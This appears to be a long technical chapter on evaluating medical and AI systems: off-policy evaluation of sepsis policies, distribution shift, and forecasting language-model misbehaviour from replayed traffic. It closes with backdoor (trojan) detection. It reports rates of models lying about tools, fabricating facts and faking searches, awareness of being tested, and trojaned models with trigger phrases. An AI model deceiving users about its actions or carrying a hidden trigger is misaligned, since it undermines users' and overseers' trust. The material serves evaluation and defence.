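Confidence bounds account for sampling error but not for false assumptions about how the records were produced. Off-policy evaluation requires *overlap*, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. Suppose the doctors had never given B to severe cases. The plain weighted estimate would count those 500 patients as failures and come to 45%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh show that when outcomes cannot be negative, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate, so their bound remains valid. The self-normalised estimate would drop the severe cases without warning and come to 90%, the recovery rate of the mild ones.

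The records must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If the hospital had not recorded severity, every patient on B would get a weight of 5 and the estimate would be 67.5%, so the hospital would reject a policy better than its current one. This problem is called *hidden confounding*. It can also make a bad policy look good, for instance when doctors reserve a harsh treatment for patients who seem strong enough to survive it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical check can verify that the data contain every confounder. Clinicians have to judge this from their knowledge of the disease.

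An advertising system avoids the problem if it chooses at random with known probabilities and logs those probabilities. Doctors leave no such log, as *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out, so the evaluator has to estimate how likely they were to choose each treatment from the same incomplete records. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops estimates for cases where part of the patient's state is hidden, and tests them on simulated sepsis patients. Such methods replace the assumption that nothing is hidden with assumptions about how the recorded variables relate to the hidden ones.

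Finally, the records have to be correct, including the order of events. For example, a patient's blood pressure may fall and then recover after a doctor gives a drug. If this all happens within four hours, a four-hour summary may show a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug. An algorithm trained on such summaries could learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal blood pressure.

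*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the result would change if an assumption were false by a stated amount. Suppose the hospital has no record of severity but believes that each patient's true chance of receiving B was between 10% and 30%. The true weights then lie between 3.3 and 10. Giving the highest weight to the 135 patients who recovered on B and the lowest to the 65 who did not gives a self-normalised estimate of 86%. Reversing the weights gives 41%. The true value of 75% lies inside this range, but so do values low enough to make the policy seriously harmful. The analysis cannot determine which limits on the hidden influence are realistic.

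### The sepsis policies

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned a policy from hospital records. Every four hours, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of doses. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, the median estimates were 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations also had the lowest mortality.

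Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of that system's developers, examined a similar policy. Their test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even when the policy was simply the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had received the matching treatment throughout.

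One self-normalised method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy's recommendations was not good evidence for that policy either. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and found the same U-shaped curve for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce most of the curve.

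Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a warning sign in the original paper's results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model. They also built a copy of the model, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one case they show, the copy recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure, yet the copy's estimated value was high. A high off-policy score can therefore coexist with advice that doctors would recognise as dangerous. This does not prove that the original system would have done the same, because they did not have the original code, chose sicker patients and used one-hour periods.

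A later study used better safeguards on a narrower question. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add vasopressin as a second drug. They tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule.

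To measure how easily confounding could explain this, the researchers calculated an *E-value*, the smallest association that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to produce the whole effect. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1, the formula is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

Because death was common, the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio, so $R = \sqrt{1/0.81} \approx 1.11$ and $E \approx 1.46$. A hidden factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival about 46% more likely could explain the result. The same calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect gives only 1.27. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either might have effects that large.

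The result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour periods or gave equal weight to each component of the reward. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a clinical review of the study, earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, but they are a reason for caution.

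### Accurate predictions and harmful decisions

Many medical systems only predict an outcome and leave the decision to a doctor or a fixed rule. High accuracy does not show that the resulting decisions help patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

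Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, the hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, and radiotherapy lengthens life only for patients with fast-growing tumours. *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors | AUC |
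|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 120 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those with a good forecast | 70% | 20% | 90 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, 30 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such *self-fulfilling prophecies* arise under broad conditions when a hospital reserves a beneficial treatment for patients with good forecasts. Conversely, if doctors give an effective treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them die, the model's measured performance falls, and the hospital may withdraw a model that was saving lives.

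A second measure, *calibration*, requires that about 50% of patients survive when the model predicts a 50% chance of survival. Measuring it would reveal a change in the example, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment. Either no patient's treatment changed, or the changes had no effect on outcomes. A hospital that requires stable calibration therefore excludes any model that improves treatment. The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an old policy that treated everyone or no one, but this is enough to show that accuracy alone cannot establish benefit.

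### How deployment changes the population

Once deployed, a policy shapes the records that developers use to build and test the next version. Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this problem *performative prediction*. In their setting, a model $\theta$ is applied to data from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the model, so a test on older data measures its error on the wrong distribution. Repeated retraining may settle on a stable model, which predicts well on the data it produces but is not necessarily good for patients.

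In the radiotherapy example, retraining would correct the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 20%. The model would be well calibrated again, but the hospital would still withhold treatment from the same patients, so its new records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Deployment would have removed the overlap needed to discover the mistake, and collecting more records under the same policy would not restore it.

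The hospital could prevent this by assigning some treatments at random, with recorded probabilities, wherever doctors are unsure which is better. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that allow several actions for each patient, because more of the old records then receive some weight. They also advise keeping policies close to what doctors already do, which makes an evaluation more reliable but rules out the large departures that might offer the greatest gains.

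### Language models and agents

Companies that run language models have enormous logs, which developers would like to use to judge a new model before release. Unlike hospitals, they can run the new model on an old request and see what it writes, but they still do not know how the user would have reacted. Ordinary probability weights are also unstable for long answers. *OTROPE* (2026) avoids probabilities and matches scored answers from the old model with unscored answers from the new one, using *optimal transport*, a method for pairing two collections at the lowest total distance. If the new model writes an answer unlike anything in the logs, even the best match may be a poor guide to that answer's quality.

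*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that user ratings can reintroduce confounding, because the same traits can influence both which model people choose and how they judge its output. For example, experts might choose the strongest model and also rate most harshly, which would make that model look worse than it is. To address this, the paper combines the logs with data from a randomised experiment.

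An agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and these also change the situation it faces next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on recorded runs and then simulates the new agent inside it. This method needs no weights, but its estimate is only as good as the simulation and can be badly wrong. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, the best policy under a learned model of patients had an estimated value of about 70, although a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50 for stays of average length.

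### Randomised trials and staged release

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives which treatment, so hidden causes don't influence the assignment. For a prediction model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised* trial, which randomly gives some doctors access to the model and others none, then compares their patients' outcomes. Randomising individual patients could obscure the difference between the groups, because doctors learn from the model and may apply what they learn to all their patients.

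Such a trial measures the policy that results when doctors receive the system's advice. This is rarely the system's own policy, because doctors may follow the advice, ignore it, or choose something in between. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies this in critical care physicians. It separates decisions that follow a treatment plan the AI mentioned from those that choose a neighbouring dose or a different plan, and compares physicians' choices with a simulation in which they always agree with the AI. An off-policy estimate that assumes full agreement therefore evaluates a different policy from the one hospitals will end up with.

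Trials must be large because most improvements are modest. In a medical trial with the usual two-sided 5% test, detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 16% with 80% power takes about 1,440 patients in each group. If each doctor treats 50 of them and outcomes among the same doctor's patients have a correlation of 0.02, the number roughly doubles. Even a trial that large may miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

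Staged release lets a hospital look for obvious problems first. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registration, says the developers of the 2018 sepsis system began in "shadow mode", showing its advice on patient data to off-duty clinicians, and planned to run it next at the bedside in four intensive care units. Shadow mode can reveal software faults and alarming advice, but because nobody acts on the recommendations, it cannot show whether patients would do better. The bedside study could not show this either. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), another copy of the registration, lists it as an observational study of 64 patients, with no update since February 2023.

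MediFind's *Clinical Decision Support Assistance to Randomize Patients* describes a plan at the Cleveland Clinic to assign 300 patients to early or late treatment with vasopressin, starting in April 2025. The trial directly addresses part of the question by testing the timing of the drug, but it does not test the learned rule, and it is small for detecting a difference in deaths. A hospital that later adopts such a rule could introduce it ward by ward in random order. Each stage would provide a fair comparison between wards with and without the rule, and the hospital could stop before a harmful policy reached everyone.

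## Carrying the result from the test to conditions of use

A randomised trial measures a system where people will use it, but it is slow and requires a system that is nearly ready for release. Most evidence gathered before a trial comes from other inputs, such as questions that pharmacists wrote, a public benchmark or last year's patients. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the test distribution $Q$ and the deployment distribution $P$. A bound on the medication assistant's failure rate under $Q$ does not limit its failure rate under $P$ without an assumption that links the two distributions.

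The proof takes two lines. Let $A$ be the set of questions on which the assistant fails. With $n$ independent test questions,

$$P(\text{clean result}) = (1-Q(A))^n \ge 1 - nQ(A),$$
$$\text{failure rate in use} = P(A).$$

As Kaur points out, $Q(A)$ can be arbitrarily close to 0 while $P(A)$ is arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the assistant fails on one in a million of the questions the pharmacists might write but on 90% of those patients send. A test of 3,000 of the pharmacists' questions will still show no failures at least 99.7% of the time.

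The simplest way to carry a test result over to use is to bound how much more common any kind of question is in use than in the test. Let $P$ be the distribution of questions in use and $Q$ the test distribution. If $P(A) \le B\,Q(A)$ for every set $A$ of questions, the failure rate in use is at most $B$ times the rate under $Q$. With $B = 20$, a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate under $Q$ becomes a bound of 2% in use. The test results contain no information about $B$, so the evaluator needs another source for it, such as a sample of real questions.

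### Reweighting the test results

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose in 0.1% of answers about adults and 5% of answers about children. If 1% of questions concern children, its failure rate is

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% \approx 0.15\%.$$

If 20% concern children, it is

$$0.80 \times 0.1\% + 0.20 \times 5\% = 1.08\%.$$

At a million questions a month, the same assistant would give about 1,500 dangerous answers in the first case and 10,800 in the second.

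An evaluator who knows the new mix can do this calculation before release. The calculation is valid only if the failure rate within each group stays the same, which would be false if the pharmacists always stated a child's weight and parents usually leave it out. It also requires enough test questions in each group. A test of 3,000 questions with 1% about children has only 30 of them, and about 21% of such tests would show no failure on a child's dose. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate for children would still be 9.5% in those tests. It is better to write 1,500 questions about children and then reduce their weight when calculating the overall failure rate.

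Groups have to be named in advance. A more general method gives every question its own weight, the *density ratio* $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of question $x$ in use and in the test. The average of $w(x)h(x)$ over the test questions, where $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure, then estimates the failure rate in use, by the same identity as importance sampling. Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for free text, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The evaluator trains it on equal numbers of test questions and real questions to tell which is which. If it gives question $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of being real, then

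$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

A question that looks equally typical of both sources gets a weight of 1, and one that looks 80% likely to be real gets a weight of 4.

This method needs only unlabelled questions from real use, but it assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, that the chance of failure on any given question is the same in both settings, and that every kind of real question has some chance of appearing in the test. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. If 1% of the 3,000 test questions are about children and reweighting raises that share to 20%, the effective sample size falls to about 650, and the estimate for children is still based on 30 questions.

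The overlap requirement is hard to meet with ordinary benchmarks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers gave a detector model transcripts from several kinds of standard test and from real conversations. The model classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. When a classifier can separate two sources this well, nearly all the test questions get weights close to zero, and most real questions have no counterpart in the test.

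### A bound with a term that needs labels

Shai Ben-David and colleagues took a different approach in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let $H$ be the set of models that a learning method could produce, and let $e_Q(h)$ and $e_P(h)$ be the error rates of model $h$ in the test and in use. Any two models in $H$ disagree on some share of test questions and some share of real ones. Let $D$ be the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. Finally, let $h^*$ be the model in $H$ with the lowest combined error, $\lambda = e_Q(h^*) + e_P(h^*)$. Then

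$$e_P(h) \le e_Q(h) + D + \lambda.$$

In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most $D$ more than in the test, and in the test they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts proves the bound.

An evaluator can measure $e_Q(h)$ on the labelled test and estimate $D$ from unlabelled questions, but estimating $\lambda$ requires correct answers to questions from real use. Suppose 2% of patients' questions are about the maximum dose of a drug, and a regulator lowers that dose. Patients ask the same questions as before, so $D$ is zero and every density ratio is 1. But the correct answer to 2% of the questions has changed, so no single model can answer them correctly both before and after the change, and $\lambda$ is at least 2%. An assistant that keeps giving the old dose will fail about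 20 times as often as it did in the test, and the evaluator could not detect this from the unlabelled questions.

$D$ can also make the bound uninformative. If large neural networks can tell test questions from real ones, $H$ contains pairs of models that agree on nearly every test question and disagree on nearly every real one. $D$ is then close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The theorem is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for calculating a limit on the error rate.

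### Estimating accuracy without labels

Evaluators often have many unlabelled questions from real use and want to estimate the model's accuracy on them without labelling any. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this using the model's confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of test questions with confidence above it equals the model's accuracy on the test. If the model is right on 94% of test questions, the threshold is the confidence that 94% of them exceed. If only 88% of real questions exceed it, the estimated accuracy in use is 88%.

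On image and text classification tasks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The paper also proves that no such method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. The method fails when the model is confidently wrong about something new. Its accuracy estimate would also rise if someone merely lowered the assistant's temperature. For language models, the confidence scores are often weak, as Kotte's name-finding experiments showed.

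Another method measures how often models disagree. If two assistants recommend different doses for a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 6% of real questions, their average error rate is at least 3%. This lower limit requires no assumptions about how real questions differ from test questions. Disagreement gives no matching upper limit, because both assistants may give the same wrong answer.

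Estimating error from the disagreement between models requires assumptions about how their errors coincide. Yiding Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that two copies of an image classifier that differ only in the randomness of their training disagree at a rate close to their error rate. They proved that this holds on average if the copies, taken together, are well calibrated. On many datasets, when many models' accuracies before a shift are plotted against their accuracies after it, the points fall on a straight line. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that the rates at which pairs of these models agree fall on nearly the same line. An evaluator can fit the line to the agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to predict accuracy after the shift. On some data, such as images of tissue from a new hospital, the accuracies do not fall on a line. The agreement rates usually do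 not either, so an evaluator can usually see that the prediction may be unreliable.

A 2024 study extended this method to fine-tuned language models. The method worked when each copy started with a different random output layer, but changing only the order of the training data generally left the copies too similar. Separately developed language models may also be too similar. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct dose than it appears.

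### Safety benchmarks and real queries

Kaur measured how much AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, resemble 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of shared vocabulary where identical texts score 1, pairs of benchmark prompts average 0.18, while pairs of a benchmark prompt and a real query average 0.057. The averages are 0.19 and 0.055 on a measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning. By two further measures of distance, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as they are from the real queries, so they do not represent a single pattern of use.

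Part of this gap reflects how varied ordinary queries are, since a request for a recipe and a question about code also have little in common. Similarity in wording is also different from similarity in failure rates. But the figures do show that these benchmarks are not samples of everyday traffic, and that an evaluator who treats them as such needs to justify doing so.

Kaur cautions that the comparison covers only ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. A benchmark of attacks may differ greatly from ordinary queries but closely resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Testing that resemblance would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Even with such a collection, reweighting would be of limited use, because attackers look for the questions on which a system fails. For an attacker, $P(A)$ can approach 1 even if other users rarely ask those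 questions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The company developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

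In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. An alert matters most for patients with sepsis who have not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 such patients, 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

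Differences between the patients explain only part of the drop. Epic had defined sepsis partly through billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The AUC of 0.63 also measures how well the model identified patients at any time before sepsis began. When the team instead tested whether a score predicted sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, much closer to Epic's figures. Epic and the Michigan team were therefore partly estimating different quantities, so reweighting the patients would not have reconciled their results.

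The pandemic caused a clear distribution shift. Several of the same researchers studied 24 hospitals and found that the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of Covid-19. The model had not changed, but many of the new patients had fevers and fast breathing from Covid-19 rather than from the condition it was built to detect.

Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the news outlet STAT, the company adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The dependence on antibiotic orders mattered because much of the original model's apparent predictive ability came from doctors' own decisions, as a 2024 study in *NEJM AI* showed. On Michigan data from 2018 to 2020, the original model had an AUC of 0.62 when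 the researchers counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to 0.5 when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

Alerts that predict poorly at one hospital may still be useful at another. In a randomised trial with about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department, doctors and pharmacists who saw the alerts gave antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A hospital can find out how well the model predicts for its own patients by running it without showing staff the alerts and checking the results. With 300 sepsis patients, it could measure a detection rate of 33% to within about five percentage points.

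### Tests built from recorded traffic

A developer that already runs a similar system can draw its test questions from real use. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, so the company can compare its forecasts with what happened.

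The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search.

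| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a kind of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and the forecasts were right in 12 of them. OpenAI's older test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right in seven. But nobody knows before release which changes will be large, and over all 27 cases the forecasts were right in 20 and the older test in 16.

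Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast of their rates will correlate with the real rates. The correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and repeating the previous model's rates gives 0.87. By the preregistered scoring rule, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse in most of the others.

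The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, so that the questions were identical. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5, which is encouraging for the basic idea, at least between successive versions of one product.

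The method has limits that a better simulation would not remove. The sample left out business customers, software developers and conversations with attached files. One million conversations will probably not include a failure that occurs once in ten million. The same grader scores the replies before and after release, so close agreement between the predicted and observed counts shows that the company can predict the grader's count but doesn't show that the count is right.

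OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the method again in July. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure the quality of the simulation, not the accuracy of a forecast. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer that wants a track record of its forecasts has to keep running the old procedure alongside the new one.

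Outside evaluators do not have such logs, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models. The estimated rates were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest, because the old chats contain few such tasks and so overlap too little with current use.

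Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and accounts, and a developer can't run an untested model on live systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%), and its predecessor received 73 (0.135%). A judge that had to pick the real transcript from each pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the result as evidence more about use inside the company than about use by customers.

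### When a result expires

The two-line proof also applies when the questions stay the same and the system changes. A new version fails on a different set of questions, and a clean test of the old version does not limit how many real questions belong to that set. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models under their existing names, while some products kept using the July versions. OpenAI therefore labelled the versions by month and assessed the new ones separately. Updates can also make a system worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw regressions in both models' resistance to jailbreaks and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

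After a small update, an evaluator can carry over part of the old result. If the old and new assistants recommend different doses on a share $d$ of real questions, the failure rate can rise by at most $d$, because every new failure is a changed answer. The company can measure $d$ without labels by running both versions on the same traffic. If 0.4% of doses change, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in use becomes 0.5%. Pharmacists can tighten the new bound by reading only the changed answers.

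A system that keeps learning after release goes through such updates all the time. Suppose the company retrains the assistant every week on patients' ratings, and patients prefer short answers. The warnings may gradually disappear. Each week's change is small, but the bounds add up, and after ten weeks at 0.4% the bound is 4.1%. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan in advance stating which changes they will make to a learned model and how they will test each one. The approval then stays valid through the planned changes, but only if the manufacturer runs the tests.

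New tools change both the inputs a system receives and what counts as a failure. If the assistant can order medicines, it also has to read pharmacies' web pages, which were not in the test, and a wrong dose may be delivered to the patient instead of appearing on a screen. OpenAI published its report on Astra on September 3, 2026, and added an appendix on September 29 for "dots", always-on agents that use the same model weights but are a new system to test.

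A result can also stop holding when the system itself has not changed, as happened with the sepsis model during the pandemic. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than between successive releases, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors should therefore treat safety as a limit on risk that they check continuously, with a stated uncertainty, while the system is in use. They acknowledge that correct labels may arrive late or never.

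Some of this monitoring needs no labels. The assistant fails on 0.1% of questions about adults and 5% of questions about children. If the company tolerates an overall failure rate of 0.5%, the assistant reaches that limit when about 8% of questions concern children. The company can count those questions every day and withdraw its approval when the share gets close to 8%. This count would not reveal a change in the failure rate within either group, so pharmacists also need to read a random sample of real answers. Reading 600 answers takes them 50 hours, and if none contains a dangerous dose, the upper bound on that month's failure rate is 0.5%.

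## Training a detector of hidden faults and testing the detector

Some faults stay hidden even when the test questions match real use. Suppose the company builds its medication assistant on a downloaded model, and someone has tampered with that model so that it gives normal doses unless the question contains a certain phrase. Pharmacists who never type the phrase will find nothing wrong. Security researchers call such a fault a *trojan* or *backdoor*, and the phrase its *trigger*.

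To look for trojans, an evaluator can train many models, some with a trojan and some without, describe each one by a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. This detector classifies an entire model, unlike a judge, which grades single answers.

### How a classifier learns from models

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed an early version, called Meta Neural Trojan Detection, for evaluators with only black-box access to the suspect model.

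1. The evaluator trains a collection of stand-ins, called *shadow models*, to do the same task as the suspect. Some are clean, and the others contain trojans of many different kinds.
2. Every shadow model receives the same $k$ queries. If there are ten queries and ten possible classes, the model's confidence in each class gives 100 numbers, which are its features.
3. A *meta-classifier* learns to predict from these features whether a model has a trojan. The training also adjusts the queries, so that they draw out the differences between clean and trojaned models.
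4. The evaluator sends the tuned queries to the suspect, and the meta-classifier turns the replies into a score.

Let $f_i$ be shadow model $i$, let $b_i$ be 1 if it has a trojan and 0 otherwise, and let $g_\theta$ be the meta-classifier. The third step then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;x_1,\dots,x_k}\;\sum_{i} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_k)),\,b_i\bigr),$$

where $L$ penalises wrong predictions. Over image, speech, text and tabular tasks, the average AUC (here the chance that a trojaned model scores higher than a clean one) was 97%, with ten queries and a clean dataset 2% of the size used to train the trojaned models. It fell to about 90% against attackers who knew how the system worked, even though the evaluator chose part of the detector at random for each test so that nobody could prepare for it.

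The same approach works for faults that arise in ordinary training. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, collected more than 600 image classifiers and trained other models, which they call assessors, to judge whether a classifier copes with rotated, brightened or resized pictures. For rotation, they turn each test picture to 31 angles between −15° and 15° and record a signal from inside the network, such as the average activity of a layer. If $s_i(x)$ is the signal for picture $x$ at angle $i$, each pair of angles gets the number

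$$\delta_{ij} = \sqrt{E_x\bigl[(s_i(x) - s_j(x))^2\bigr]}.$$

This produces a 31-by-31 grid. The assessor learns from 80 features of the grid, such as asymmetry and abrupt jumps. Twelve of the classifiers scored almost the same on a standard robustness formula, but their grids looked very different, and only five were labeled "invariant". These labels are well founded because anyone can check them by rotating a picture and seeing whether the classifier changes its answer.

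### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested trojan detectors on a much larger scale. Its TrojAI programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with nine billion weights. In each round, research teams received labelled models to train their detectors on and submitted the detectors as software. A test server with no internet connection then ran the detectors on *sequestered* models, which the teams never saw.

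Most of the teams' detectors used one of two strategies. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's weights, without running the model. *Trigger search*, which the researchers call trigger inversion, uses the model's behaviour to look for a small change to the input, such as a patch on a picture or a phrase in a text, that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many inputs.

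*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest forms of weight analysis. The method selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned models in the training set and fits a linear classifier to them. In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one design started from the same published network, so the method first subtracts that network's weights to leave only the changes from later training.

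Choosing 1,000 features from so many weights can easily pick out weights that separate the training models only by chance. Suppose the evaluator has 50 clean and 50 trojaned models, and each model has 100 million weights, none of them related to trojans. If the weights vary independently, the best 1,000 will still each separate the training models with an AUC of about 0.75 or more. The evaluator can tell whether the classifier relies on a real pattern only by testing it on other models.

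Many of the patterns were real. The table compares the linear classifier's AUC with the best trigger-search result Reese and colleagues list for the same round.

| Task and date of the round | Training models | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
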